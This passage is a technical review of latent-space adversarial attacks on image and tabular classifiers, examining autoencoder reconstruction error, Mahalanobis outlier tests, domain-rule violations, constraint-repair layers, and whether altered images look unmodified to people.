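A better autoencoder would change the input less, and many exist for images. *Déjà-VAE* (2026) compares several by encoding and decoding 179 images repeatedly. It scores the copies by PSNR, a logarithmic measure on which 10 more points mean one-tenth the squared error. After five passes, the VAE of Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 22.1 and that of the newer FLUX.2 scored 29.9. After 25 passes, they scored 9.6 and 15.0, while the paper's own method, which needs no training, kept FLUX.2 at 32.0. An attack usually encodes its input only once, so most of this gain would matter only if someone encoded the attacked image again.

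A smaller pixel error may not help the classifier much. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on reconstructed photographs and tested on real ones reached 70.5% accuracy with the VAE of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 70.6% with that of Flux, compared with 73.0% without a VAE. Most of the damage was to fine detail. In a test of high-frequency content alone, accuracy fell from 51.6% to about 38% with either VAE. Like the accuracy delta, these tests involve retraining, so they measure lost information and do not give b.

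For tables, a longer code or a smaller β usually improves reconstruction, but at the cost in realism described in the previous section.

More data should avoid that trade-off, but He and colleagues did not vary the amount of data within a dataset. Comparisons between datasets give mixed evidence. Phishing and Pendigits have almost the same number of records, but R² is 0.83 for Phishing and 0.94 for Pendigits, probably because the Phishing VAE has to compress its records much more.

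Normalizing flows remove the reconstruction error because the decoder is the exact inverse of the encoder. In *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization*, Yüksel, Stich and colleagues (2021) tested latent perturbations as extra training data for image classifiers. When they used the VAE-GANs of Stutz and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, test accuracy fell below that of ordinary training. With flows it rose, reaching 96.6% on CIFAR-10. Yüksel and colleagues suggest that inexact encoding and decoding caused the drop with VAE-GANs. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reconstruction, because a flow differs from a VAE-GAN in many other ways, including having a latent code with as many dimensions as the image.

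*AFLOW* (2023) describes an attack that optimises an image's latent code in a normalising flow, then limits how far each pixel can move from the original. A flow reconstructs its input exactly, so the attack can use that entire limit. But a flow can also produce any image, realistic or not, and standard flows assume continuous data, so they are awkward to use on tables with categorical columns.

### Keeping the original and adding the difference

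Another remedy leaves the autoencoder as it is and changes what the attack returns. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* adds only the decoded difference to the original image, which is the same as returning

dec(z + δ) + ( x − dec(z) )

The second part is whatever the decoder failed to reproduce, added back unchanged. In the toy case, the record (1, 2.5) with δ = 1.5 becomes (2.5, 5.5). This is exactly as far from the decoder's line as the original was, so the attack has not made the record less typical. The no-attack baseline is zero as long as the attacker starts only from correctly classified inputs, as in this study.

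The toy decoder is linear, though. With a real decoder, detail that the VAE missed in one image may not suit another. This problem arose in the study when a targeted attack started from an image of the target class. Adding the source image's leftover detail distorted the target, so the method had to subtract that detail before encoding.

The direct test of the remedy is visual. Without the added difference, the attacked images were blurred, had distorted colours and lost fine detail. There is numerical support in a comparison with Latent-HSJA, an attack that returns a GAN's output directly. Both attacks had to change a classifier's prediction of gender from a photograph of a face, and both saw only its labels. LPIPS, a learned measure of visible difference, gives these distances from the original:

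| Queries to the classifier | Latent-HSJA | Adding the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.052 | 0.111 |
| 3,000 | 0.041 | 0.022 |
| 5,000 | 0.039 | 0.014 |
| 10,000 | 0.037 | 0.010 |

Latent-HSJA levels off near 0.037, as expected if reconstruction error sets a minimum that more searching cannot lower. The other attack starts out worse but keeps improving. Such a minimum is the most likely explanation for the difference, but the two attacks also use different generators and search methods.

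The paper also argues that adding the difference enlarges the search space from k dimensions, where k is the length of the code, to as many as 2k. Its theorem covers differences between any two decoded images, but dec(z) is fixed for a particular input. The attack can therefore reach only a shifted copy of the decoder's outputs, which still has at most k dimensions, so any improvement for a single image must come from the shift.

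The remedy makes the attack depend less on how well the autoencoder matches the images. A single ordinary autoencoder trained on ImageNet photographs also worked on faces and pictures of places. But this weakens the argument for realism, because a decoder that has learned little about faces cannot be relied on to keep a face typical.

One could apply the same idea to categories in a table by changing a category only where dec(z + δ) and dec(z) differ. A German record would then keep its original value wherever the VAE copied a category wrongly, unless the attack itself changed that category. The search would have to run the classifier on this combined record, because its label may differ from that of the decoded one.

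Researchers can also start from inputs that have no reconstruction error. *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (2020) introduces a dataset in which each photograph is replaced by a close match that a GAN generates from a latent code. Every starting image is then exactly on the learned manifold, so any later change comes from the attack. However, the results apply to the replacement images, and a classifier may behave differently on the real photographs.

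## Do attacked table records stay within the data distribution?

He et al. judge whether an attacked record is typical by how far its latent code lies from the centre of the training codes. By this measure, their attack produces far fewer outliers than direct attacks on four of the six datasets and slightly more on the other two. However, the measure uses only the code, so a record that breaks the patterns in the data can still count as typical. Another group used a different detector, which flagged about half or more of the attack's successes.

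### The outlier test

Ordinary distance from the centre is a poor measure of how unusual a code is, because codes may vary a lot in one direction and hardly at all in another. The test therefore uses the Mahalanobis distance:

√( (z + δ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z + δ − μ) )

Here μ is the average code of the training records, and Σ is the covariance matrix of those codes, which describes how much each coordinate varies and how each pair varies together. With a single coordinate, the formula gives the number of standard deviations from the mean.

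With more coordinates, the Mahalanobis distance depends heavily on correlations. Suppose two quantities each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.99, and both start at their averages. Raising both by 0.5 gives a Mahalanobis distance of 0.5. Raising one by 0.5 and lowering the other by 0.5 gives a distance of 7.1, although both changes have the same Euclidean length. The two quantities almost always rise and fall together in the data, so even a small gap between them is very unusual.

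The cut-off comes from the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per coordinate, which the squared distances follow if the codes follow a Gaussian. In that case, 95% of squared distances fall below 26.3 for a code of 16 numbers and below 15.5 for a code of 8. The test flags anything beyond the cut-off, so it should also flag about 5% of unattacked records.

He and colleagues call the flagged share the outlier rate and combine it with the attack success rate:

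in-distribution success rate = attack success rate × (1 − outlier rate)

Their attack fooled the MLP on 51.0% of the Adult records with an outlier rate of 16.5%, so its in-distribution success rate is 51.0% × (1 − 0.165) = 42.6%.

### Results on six datasets

The table gives in-distribution success rates against the MLP, in percent, with outlier rates in brackets. It leaves out German, where every latent attack mostly failed because the VAE reconstructed the records badly.

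| Attack | Adult | Phishing | Electricity | Pendigits | Covertype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct FGSM | 20.8 (78.2) | 0.0 (100.0) | 59.6 (0.0) | 77.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (100.0) |
| Direct PGD | 20.8 (78.2) | 0.0 (100.0) | 62.6 (0.0) | 85.0 (0.5) | 0.0 (100.0) |
| Latent PGD | 12.2 (79.4) | 21.0 (77.4) | 66.4 (9.3) | 61.8 (6.4) | 45.7 (46.3) |
| DeltaZ | 50.0 (31.9) | 79.6 (3.6) | 64.6 (1.8) | not applicable | not applicable |
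| Latent Carlini and Wagner | 42.6 (16.5) | 80.6 (17.8) | 77.8 (3.0) | 85.8 (5.5) | 56.7 (36.1) |

On Adult, FGSM fooled the MLP on 95.8% of records, but 78.2% of its successes were outliers. All of its successes on Phishing were outliers, and none on Electricity were. He et al. conclude that the VAE-based attacks have lower outlier rates "across all datasets", but in their results this does not hold for Electricity or Pendigits.

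Correlations between columns probably explain the extreme results for direct attacks. FGSM moves every numerical column up or down by the same amount, without accounting for these correlations. Phishing has 57 numerical columns, and many describe the same web address, so some pairs are probably very highly correlated. Moving such a pair apart produces a huge Mahalanobis distance, as in the example above. Electricity has only seven numerical columns, so the attack has fewer correlations to break.

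Latent PGD and the latent Carlini and Wagner attack both use gradients to search for an additive change to the same code, and both use the same decoder. On the Adult dataset, latent PGD had an outlier rate of 79.4%, no better than the direct attacks, while the Carlini and Wagner version had a rate of 16.5%. Passing a change through a decoder is therefore not enough to keep the result typical by this test.

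Over all six datasets and three classifiers, the Carlini and Wagner version had the highest in-distribution success rate in 11 of 18 cases. DeltaZ beat it in three:

- Adult with the MLP, by 50.0% to 42.6%
- Adult with the soft decision tree, by 47.8% to 43.8%
- Phishing with TabTransformer, by 82.0% to 80.6%

Direct PGD won the other four comparisons, three on German and one with the soft decision tree on Pendigits, where it reached 84.8% against 51.4%. He et al. point out that their attack always came first or second among the latent attacks, but on Pendigits and Covertype there were only two latent attacks, so it could not have ranked lower.

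### Where the test goes wrong

A direct attack changes the record without choosing a code, so the formula does not apply to it as written. He and colleagues do not explain how they handled this. The obvious way is to encode the altered record and test the resulting code, but an encoder can discard the part of the change that makes the record unrealistic.

When the direct attack's records are encoded, the test can pass a record that breaks the data's pattern and flag one that follows it. In the toy case, x₂ is always twice x₁. Suppose the codes have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the original record is (1, 2). The direct attack changes it to (2.5, 2), which is 1.34 away from the line that all the data follow. An encoder that picks the nearest point on the line gives this record a code of 1.3, so it passes the cut-off of 1.96 for one coordinate. The latent attack produces (2.5, 5), which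 lies exactly on the line but has a code of 2.5, so the test flags it. If He and colleagues did encode the direct attacks' records, this could explain some of the zeros on Electricity, and the test would have been biased against their own attack there.

The test can also make attacked records look more typical than they are, because it measures distance from the centre of all the codes together, while the classification head trains the VAE to keep the classes apart. Suppose one class has codes around −3 and the other around 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The overall mean is 0 and the overall standard deviation is about 3.2. A code of 0 then has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, the most typical value possible, even though it lies in a gap between the classes, three within-class standard deviations from the centre of each. An attack with κ = 0 stops at the decision boundary, which may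 well run through this gap.

*Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) proposes a detector that would catch such a code by comparing each record only with real records of the class that the classifier now assigns to it. In the paper's loan approval example, a high credit score usually leads to approval, but an applicant with a low score needs other strengths, such as a good income. An applicant with a low score and a low income is ordinary among all applicants but would stand out among the approved ones.

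This is a good way for a defender to find attacks, but less suitable as a measure of realism. A successful adversarial example still belongs to its original class, so it should look somewhat odd among members of the class the classifier assigned it to. A real record that the classifier misclassifies would look odd there too.

The test may also be too harsh on latent PGD. A VAE can leave some coordinates of its code unused, which means the encoder gives them nearly the same mean for every record and the decoder hardly responds to them. This is quite likely for Adult, which has a code of 16 numbers for 12 columns. If Σ comes from the encoder's means, an unused coordinate has a tiny variance, so even a small movement along it produces a large Mahalanobis distance. PGD moves an unused coordinate as far as any other, whereas the Carlini and Wagner version, which accounts for the size of the gradient,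 would barely move it.

A rough calculation supports this explanation. If every coordinate had a standard deviation of 1, moving all 16 by 0.5 in directions unrelated to the code's position would raise the flagged share from 5% to about 17%, but the observed share was 79.4%. Unless PGD pushed most codes outwards, the codes must have a standard deviation well below 1 in some directions. The decoded records might then be ordinary even though their codes are unusual. Testing the decoded records directly would show whether they are.

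DeltaZ, by contrast, has an advantage because it can cross to the other class by reversing a coordinate's sign without changing its size. If the codes are centred on zero and the coordinates are uncorrelated, reversing a sign doesn't change the Mahalanobis distance, and shrinking a coordinate towards zero reduces it. DeltaZ's low outlier rates on Phishing and Electricity may be due as much to this symmetry as to the quality of its records.

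All of these problems have the same cause. He et al. run the test in the same latent space that the attacks search, and the Carlini and Wagner version also penalizes distance in that space. Because the test measures distance between latent codes, a small change to the code can hardly fail it, regardless of what record the decoder produces.

### The cut-off and the product

As printed, the test flags a code if its Mahalanobis distance exceeds the chi-squared value, but that value is a threshold for the squared distance. For 16 coordinates, the threshold for the distance should be 5.1, the square root of 26.3, rather than 26.3. Under a Gaussian, a typical 16-coordinate code has a distance of about 4, so the printed rule would flag almost no unaltered records and would miss very large changes.

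This may only be a misprint. The benchmark *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of test and does take the square root. Three of its authors, including He, also worked on the latent attack.

The Electricity results give reason for doubt, though. A test at the 95% level should flag about 15 of 300 unaltered records. FGSM and PGD each had about 300 successes against each of the three classifiers, and the test flagged none of them. A cut-off that is far too high would produce this result, as would data with thinner tails than a Gaussian or the encoder problem described above. Running the test on unaltered records would help settle the question and provide the missing baseline needed to interpret the outlier rates.

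The formula for the in-distribution success rate multiplies the success rate by the share of altered records that are not outliers. The printed outlier rate covers all attacked records, including failures, so the formula is correct only if successful attacks are as likely to produce outliers as failed ones. Suppose 50 of 100 attacks succeed and 20 of the altered records are outliers, all from successful attacks. Only 30% of the records are then both misclassified and typical, but the formula gives 50% × 80% = 40%.

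The published numbers are strong evidence that He and colleagues avoided this error in practice. Four datasets have 500 attacked records each, so each record adds 0.2 percentage points, and a percentage computed by counting records must end in an even digit. All 57 in-distribution success rates for these datasets do, whereas multiplying rounded percentages would give an odd last digit about half the time. The outlier rates are also consistent with counting outliers only among successful attacks. For example, the attack on the MLP for Adult succeeded on 255 records. If 213 of these were typical, the other 42 make up 16.5% of the successes, which matches the published outlier rate. When outliers are counted this way, the in-distribution success rate needs no assumption of independence.

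The outlier rates are harder to compare because they count only successful attacks, and each attack succeeds on different records. FGSM succeeded on 479 Adult records and the latent Carlini and Wagner attack on 255. If those 255 were mostly close to the decision boundary, they needed only small changes, and this alone would lower the outlier rate. In an extreme case, DeltaZ had an outlier rate of 0% against TabTransformer on Adult, but only 19 successes. The in-distribution success rate is fairer because it always divides by the same 500 records.

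### A decoder or just a shorter step?

The direct attacks in this comparison could change each column by at most 0.5. He and colleagues describe this as half of each feature's range, but they had standardised the numerical columns, so for those columns it is half a standard deviation. FGSM always uses the whole limit, even when a much smaller change would be enough, while the latent Carlini and Wagner attack looks for a small change. A fair test of the decoder would compare the latent attack with a Carlini and Wagner attack on the raw columns, which also looks for a small change, but He and colleagues did not run one.

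*TabAttackBench* supplies this baseline, although under different conditions. It covers 11 datasets and four classifiers, including an MLP and TabTransformer, and none of its attacks uses a decoder. It measures four of the seven properties proposed in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*: the length of the change, the number of changed columns, the deviation from the data distribution, and the size of changes to columns that normally vary little.

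The table shows the ranges of outlier rates across the four classifiers, in percent. DeepFool is another attack that looks for a small change. It repeatedly treats the decision boundary as flat and steps to it. BIM is PGD without the random start. COMPAS is a tabular dataset of criminal justice records.

| Direct attack | Adult | Electricity | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 14–34 | 2–9 | 6–9 |
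| DeepFool | 20–46 | 12–39 | 22–51 |
| FGSM, PGD and BIM | about 100 | 60–88 | 100 |

The Electricity figures are the most useful because the direct Carlini and Wagner attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time against three of the four classifiers on that dataset. Its outlier rate was 2% to 9%, close to the latent version's 2.2% to 4.5%. The latent version succeeded on 80% to 89% of records. On this dataset, most of the benefit seems to come from taking a short step, and the decoder may add little.

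The Adult figures can't support the same conclusion, because the direct Carlini and Wagner attack often failed on that dataset and changed the records little. On average it moved them by at most 0.13, with columns scaled to between 0 and 1, and a record that moves so little is unlikely to become an outlier. The attack may have failed because of its settings, since each of its ten rounds had only 10 optimisation steps, compared with up to 10,000 in Carlini's code.

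The benchmark's direct attacks also used a larger limit than necessary. On Electricity, the success of FGSM, PGD and BIM against the three neural networks levelled off at a limit of 0.1, but the outlier comparison used 0.3 for every dataset. A column's standard deviation is never more than half its range, so 0.3 of the range is at least 0.6 standard deviations and often much more. The larger limit probably explains part of why the same kinds of attack had outlier rates of 60% to 88% in the benchmark and 0% in the latent study. The outlier tests also differ, because the benchmark runs its test on the columns themselves.

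Small changes to a record can still make it an outlier. On a breast cancer dataset with 30 numerical columns, the Carlini and Wagner attack and DeepFool had outlier rates between 67% and 93%. On a housing dataset, the Carlini and Wagner attack had rates between 36% and 65%. A decoder could help more on data like these, but nobody has compared direct and latent Carlini and Wagner attacks on the same records with the same test.

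### Tests by another group

Zhou and colleagues tested several attacks, including the latent Carlini and Wagner attack, against an Isolation Forest. This detector splits the data at random values of random columns and counts how many splits it takes to separate a record from the rest. Unusual records need fewer splits. Zhou and colleagues trained the detector only on clean training records. It works on the table's columns, so it doesn't depend on the VAE's latent space.

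The table shows the percentage of each attack's successes that the detector flagged. CaFA is a gradient attack that enforces constraints on the columns, and MOEVA is an evolutionary search that needs no gradients. All attacks had the same limits on distance and how improbable the record could become under a learned model of the data.

| Attack | Phishing | Loans | Network traffic | Intensive care | Malware |
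|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct PGD | 70.2 | 58.1 | 98.3 | 90.4 | 75.4 |
| Latent Carlini and Wagner | 48.1 | 59.4 | 79.8 | 92.7 | 55.3 |
| CaFA | 32.7 | 21.3 | 73.7 | 63.2 | 39.7 |
| MOEVA | 38.3 | 26.5 | 70.2 | 60.6 | 48.3 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 19.4 | 10.3 | 52.9 | 33.7 | 23.2 |

The latent attack did better than direct PGD on three datasets and slightly worse on two. CaFA and MOEVA, which use no generative model, did better than the latent attack on all five. This counts against the idea that records stay typical because of the VAE.

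The Phishing column comes from the same source as the Phishing dataset of He and colleagues. Their own test flagged 8% to 18% of their attack's successes on that dataset. Besides using a different detector, Zhou and colleagues used 63 columns instead of 86 and mostly different classifiers. They also had an interest in showing that their own attack was better, and they ran the latent attack with its default settings instead of tuning it for each dataset.

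They do not report how many clean records the detector flags. An Isolation Forest's threshold is adjustable, so a rate of 48% could be far above the rate for clean records or only moderately above it. The ranking of the attacks is therefore more informative than the percentages. The network traffic column is the least reliable. With the limit on Euclidean distance used here, the latent attack lowered no classifier's accuracy by more than one percentage point on that dataset, so its figure is based on few successful attacks.

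Itzhakev and colleagues note that an Isolation Forest finds distant outliers well but can be less sensitive to subtle inconsistencies between columns. It may therefore pass a record whose values do not fit together, though any record it flags is probably quite unusual.

There is no agreed alternative. *TabularBench* (2024), a benchmark of how well neural networks for tables withstand attacks, notes that researchers have proposed several measures of imperceptibility for tables without comparing them with one another or with human judgement. This makes it hard to know which detector is right when two give different results.

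Synthetic data avoid this difficulty because the true relationships are known. Zhou and colleagues generated four datasets of four columns each from fixed equations with a little noise. One dataset sets the second column to twice the first, as in the toy case. They gave each attack the same limit on the Euclidean length of the change and measured how far its records departed from the equations, using average squared error.

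| How the columns depend on each other | Direct PGD | Latent Carlini and Wagner | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a chain | 1.42 | 1.28 | 0.14 |
| Two causes of one effect | 2.15 | 1.92 | 0.11 |
| One cause of two effects | 1.92 | 1.78 | 0.08 |
| In a loop | 2.06 | 1.92 | 0.64 |

The latent attack reduced the error by only 7% to 11% compared with direct PGD. A decoder that had learned the equations should have reduced it far more, since its output would follow them for any reasonable code. The code may have been too long for the decoder to constrain the attack much. The shortest code He and colleagues used has 8 numbers, so if Zhou and colleagues kept that setting, the code was twice as long as the record.

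## Do decoded records obey the rules of their domain?

A record can pass an outlier test and still describe something impossible. VAEs often generate such records, and on one medical table, 99.9% of the records a VAE generated broke at least one rule. He et al. say that direct attacks often violate domain constraints, but they report no test of whether their own latent attack does. The closest evidence comes from other VAEs, including one that researchers trained to produce attacks.

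### Typical but impossible

*Deep Generative Models as an Adversarial Attack Strategy for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Stoian and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a credit-scoring table that stores each customer's average and maximum transaction. The average can never exceed the maximum. Suppose the average has a mean of $50 and a standard deviation of $20, the maximum has a mean of $120 and a standard deviation of $50, and their correlation is 0.5. A record with an average of $70 and a maximum of $65 is impossible, but each value is about one standard deviation from its column's mean. The record's Mahalanobis distance is 2.1, below the 95% cut-off of 2.4 for two columns, so it passes the outlier test.

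A domain rule's boundary can lie close to many real records, unlike the cut-off of an outlier test. For example, a customer's average transaction amount cannot exceed their maximum, and the two are equal for a customer with only one transaction. Even a small decoding error that puts the average above the maximum then breaks the rule.

A constraint is a condition that every real record meets. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) use four kinds: columns the attacker cannot change, limits on single columns, column types, and relations between columns. A relation may be an inequality, such as

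maximum − average ≥ 0

or an if-then rule. In a table of house prices that Stoian and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Beyond the convexity assumption*, use, a house in zip code 98004 or 98005 must cost more than $400,000, and one in 98006 to 98008 must cost more than $225,000.

If-then rules are hard for a smooth decoder to satisfy. If two records satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so does the record halfway between them. The house price rule doesn't have this property, because it allows a $300,000 house in ZIP codes 98002 and 98006 but not at their midpoint, 98004.

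Equality rules are even harder for a decoder to satisfy. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) mentions a total debt that must equal mortgage debt plus credit card debt. A decoder that predicts the three numbers separately will almost never get the sum exactly right. It will also slightly change columns that the attacker cannot alter, such as date of birth, because it reconstructs every column.

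A VAE has an advantage with category rules, because the arg max guarantees one category per column and an attack on raw columns doesn't. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, attacked the raw columns of 1,000 network traffic records. The attack changed the classifier's output for 81.8% of them, but columns that should hold only 0 or 1 reached values as high as 247,739. Restoring valid categories and whole numbers afterwards cut the rate to 42.9%. Silva and colleagues also calculate a weighted score that discounts invalid or distant records, which reduces the 81.8% to 0.12%, but this score is not the share of valid records. They leave rules between columns to future work.

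### How often generative models break the rules

In *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*, Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024) tested five generative models on six tabular datasets with known rules. One was TVAE, a VAE designed for tables. The table shows the share of TVAE's generated records that broke at least one rule.

| Dataset | Subject | Records breaking a rule |
|---|---|---|
| URL | Phishing websites | 3.0% |
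| LCLD | Loans | 3.9% |
| News | News articles | 50.3% |
| Heloc | Home equity credit | 55.5% |
| FSP | Faults in steel plates | 66.4% |
| WiDS | Intensive care patients | 99.9% |

The other four models had similar problems. On WiDS, the best of them still broke a rule in 78% of its records.

A model can have a high violation rate even if it has learned something about the rules. WiDS has about 30 rules, many of them presumably similar to the requirement that a patient's maximum haemoglobin be at least the minimum. If a model broke each of 30 rules independently in only 10% of records, 96% of its records would break at least one.

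The result also depends on which rules the researchers wrote down, because a record that passes may still break a rule that nobody listed. Stoian and colleagues took their rules from dataset descriptions and their own expertise, and used only linear inequalities. Stoian and Giunchiglia included if-then rules and found violations in 10.3% of TVAE's records on both URL and LCLD.

These records were decoded from random codes. A latent attack stays near a real record's code, so it could have a much lower violation rate, but a small change could still make a record that barely satisfies a rule break it. The Phishing dataset of He and colleagues comes from the same source as URL, so researchers could adapt the existing rules to check the attack's output directly.

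### A VAE trained to attack

Dyrmishi and colleagues turned four generative models into attackers: TVAE and three GANs called WGAN, TableGAN and CTGAN. Each model takes a real record and outputs an altered one in a single pass. Training minimises

the model's usual loss − α · the classifier's loss + β · the size of the change

so the model learns to fool the classifier without changing the record much. They attacked three neural classifiers on URL, WiDS, Heloc and FSP. An attack counted as a success only if it changed the prediction, obeyed every rule and stayed within a distance limit.

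They also added a repair layer, which adjusts a record until it obeys the rules. They added it after training in one version and trained the model with it in the other. The table gives the range across the three classifiers for TVAE, in percent. The clean error is the share of unaltered records that the classifier mislabels.

| Dataset | Clean error | TVAE attack | Repair added after training | Repair used in training |
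|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 4–9 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 1 |
| WiDS | 19–22 | 0 | 11–14 | 10–12 |
| Heloc | 26–28 | 16–18 | 28–32 | 27–60 |
| FSP | 24–37 | 6–13 | 23–42 | 28–43 |

Without repair, the attack scored below the clean error in all 12 cases. Returning every record unchanged would have scored higher if records the classifier already mislabelled count as successes, as the comparison with clean error suggests.

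The repair layer does not change valid records, so adding it after training can produce new successes only from records that broke a rule. On WiDS, the repaired attack had a success rate of 11% to 14%, and every success came from a record that had broken a rule before repair.

Many of these recovered successes may be records that the classifier got wrong from the start. Even with the better of the two repairs, TVAE's success rate was higher than the clean error in only four of the 12 cases. The gap was more than 10 percentage points in only one of them, on Heloc, where the success rate was 60% and the clean error was 28%.

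Repair had no effect for TVAE on URL, where TVAE rarely breaks the rules. Distance is the more likely problem there. If reconstruction alone moves a record past the distance limit, the attack fails even when the classifier already mislabels that record.

Across all four models, adding repair after training raised the success rate in 38 of 48 cases, and using repair during training raised it in 37. WGAN produced the strongest attacks, with a highest success rate of 95% on Heloc.

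The distance limit is uncertain because the paper's text gives it as 0.05 and the caption of the results table gives it as 0.5. The limit is more likely 0.5, since Simonetto and colleagues used that value on two of the same datasets and one author worked on both papers. If the limit were 0.05, far fewer altered records would fall within it, so the low success rates would be weaker evidence about whether decoded records obey the rules.

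The main limitation is that this VAE's network learned a single way of attacking every record, whereas the latent Carlini and Wagner attack searches the latent space separately for each record, taking up to 300 steps. The success rates therefore don't measure how well that attack works. The rule violations are more relevant, because a search through an ordinary decoder doesn't enforce the rules either.

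### Attacks that use the rules

Some attacks work on the raw columns and take the rules into account during the search. CPGD is a version of PGD that subtracts a penalty for broken rules from the loss it maximises. Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, list the penalties:

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) |
| a = b | the absolute difference between a and b |
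| Both of two rules | The sum of their penalties |
| At least one of two rules | The smaller of their penalties |

The record with an average of $70 and a maximum of $65 would have a penalty of 5. An if-then rule uses the last row, because "if A then B" means A is false or B is true.

CPGD has trouble satisfying the rules and fooling the classifier at the same time. CAPGD, its successor, adapts its step size and starts from two points. After each step, it also recalculates any column that a rule defines exactly, such as a total.

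MOEVA, the evolutionary search from the outlier tests, keeps a population of altered records and repeatedly changes and selects them to find ones that are misclassified, close to the original and valid. This is slower than following gradients, but it also works on ordinary decision trees.

In the tests by Dyrmishi and colleagues, MOEVA had the highest success rate in nine of the 12 cases and succeeded on 99% to 100% of Heloc records. Valid adversarial records were therefore plentiful on Heloc, but TVAE's attack missed most of them.

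Gradient attacks do better on some tables. Simonetto and colleagues compared CAPGD, a gradient attack, with MOEVA on four datasets and five classifiers, counting any invalid record as a failed attack. CAPGD cut one loan classifier's accuracy from 67.0% to 2.6%, while MOEVA cut it to 24.1%. On a network traffic dataset with 360 linear rules, CAPGD had no effect on any classifier, but MOEVA cut one classifier's accuracy from 96.1% to zero. Their combined attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first and tries MOEVA only on the records where CAPGD failed.

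The two papers report very different results for CPGD. On the URL dataset, the first paper found that it succeeded against 94% of records for one classifier, while the second found that it lowered the same type of classifier's accuracy only from 94.4% to 92.8%. Differences in setup might explain this, but success rates from the two papers are clearly not interchangeable.

### A repair layer between decoder and classifier

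A latent attack could place the repair layer of Stoian and colleagues between the decoder and the classifier, so that the classifier receives only repaired records. The software would first convert the decoder's output from standard deviations back to the original units, such as dollars, because the rules are written in those units. The layer would then repair the record, and the software would rescale it for the classifier.

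The layer processes the columns in a fixed order. For each one, it uses the columns already processed to calculate the lowest and highest values the rules allow, then moves the decoded value into that range if it falls outside. For example, if the maximum is processed before the average, an average of $70 with a maximum of $65 becomes $65.

The layer must also account for rules that follow from the others. Suppose the average must be at least $5. The maximum must then be at least $5 too, because the average can't exceed it. If both decoded values are $3, the layer raises the maximum to $5 and then the average. Stoian and colleagues prove that the result always satisfies the rules if they are linear inequalities and don't contradict each other.

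Gradients can pass through the layer. If R is the matrix of derivatives of the repaired record with respect to the decoded one, the gradient for the latent attack becomes

λ · JᵀRᵀg + 2δ

For the two transaction columns, the repaired average is min(average, maximum). When the decoded average is too high, only the maximum affects the repaired record, and

Rᵀg = (0, g₁ + g₂)

where g₁ and g₂ are the derivatives of the margin with respect to the repaired average and maximum. The attack can then raise the average only by raising the maximum.

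Putting the layer inside the search has an advantage over repairing the record afterward. Suppose the classifier errs when the average is above $68. A decoded average of $70 fools it, but repair lowers the average to $65 and undoes the attack. With the layer inside the search, the margin loss would still be positive at $65, so the attack would continue by raising the maximum.

The column order also matters. If the average came first, the layer would keep it at $70 and raise the maximum to $70, and the attack would succeed immediately. Dyrmishi and colleagues used a random order, so a better order might have raised their success rates.

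Repair can make records less realistic. It can move a record off the decoder's learned surface, and the L2 penalty on the code doesn't measure that movement. Many repaired records also end up exactly on the edge of a rule, which could make them easy to spot. When Stoian and colleagues trained classifiers to tell TVAE's records from real ones, adding the layer after training raised the classifiers' average AUC from 0.892 to 0.902, so the repaired records were only slightly easier to detect.

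The original layer cannot handle if-then rules. Stoian and Giunchiglia found that with only the linear rules enforced, 13.0% of TVAE's house records and 6.8% of its URL records still broke a rule. Their extended layer moves each value to the nearest allowed one and reduces both figures to zero.

An if-then rule can leave a gap between two allowed ranges. Repair moves a decoded value in the gap to the nearer edge, so the repaired value jumps from one edge to the other when the decoded value passes the middle. The derivative is zero on both sides of the jump, so that column's gradient can't guide a search across the gap. Choosing a category by arg max causes the same problem.

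Neither layer covers non-linear rules, which some loan data have. Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories*, alternate PGD steps with repairs by a diffusion model, which also follows the gradient of a violation score. The score is the sum of the squared violations of six rules. On LCLD, they report these results:

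| Attack | Classifier accuracy under attack | Violation score |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.6% | 29.9 |
| CPGD | 51.4% | 14.3 |
| CAPGD | 30.8% | 157.8 |
| PGD with diffusion repair | 39.8% | 1.8 |

Diffusion repair greatly reduced the violations without weakening PGD, but some remained. Surprisingly, CAPGD has the worst score, even though it is designed to obey the rules. The score squares violations, so a few large ones can dominate it, and CAPGD may not have produced the fewest valid records.

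Dogoulis and colleagues describe methods that repair a generated sample by taking gradient steps in its latent code. Similarly, a latent Carlini and Wagner attack could add penalties for breaking the domain's rules to its loss. Every result would still be a decoder output, but this could not guarantee validity. For example, the attack could not satisfy an equality rule if no nearby code decodes to values that meet it exactly.

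## Do attacked images look unaltered to people?

In the tests that exist, people usually notice the changes, but nobody appears to have published a human study of a Carlini and Wagner attack run through an image VAE. In the closest test, which used a different attack on the latent codes of Stable Diffusion's VAE, eight viewers called 81% of the attacked images modified.

Other claims that latent changes are hard to see rest on weaker evidence. Zheng (2023), in *Latent Magic*, calls the changes made by an earlier attack through the same kind of VAE almost imperceptible, based on example pictures and an automatic similarity score. *Generating Out of Distribution Adversarial Attack using Latent Space Poisoning* (2020) claims that images from a VAE-based attack can fool human evaluators, and its figures give the labels people gave some altered digits. But a person can label a digit correctly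 while seeing that something is wrong with it. *Semantics Preserving Adversarial Learning* (2019) describes altered digits that look realistic but have some artefacts.

### An attack through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder

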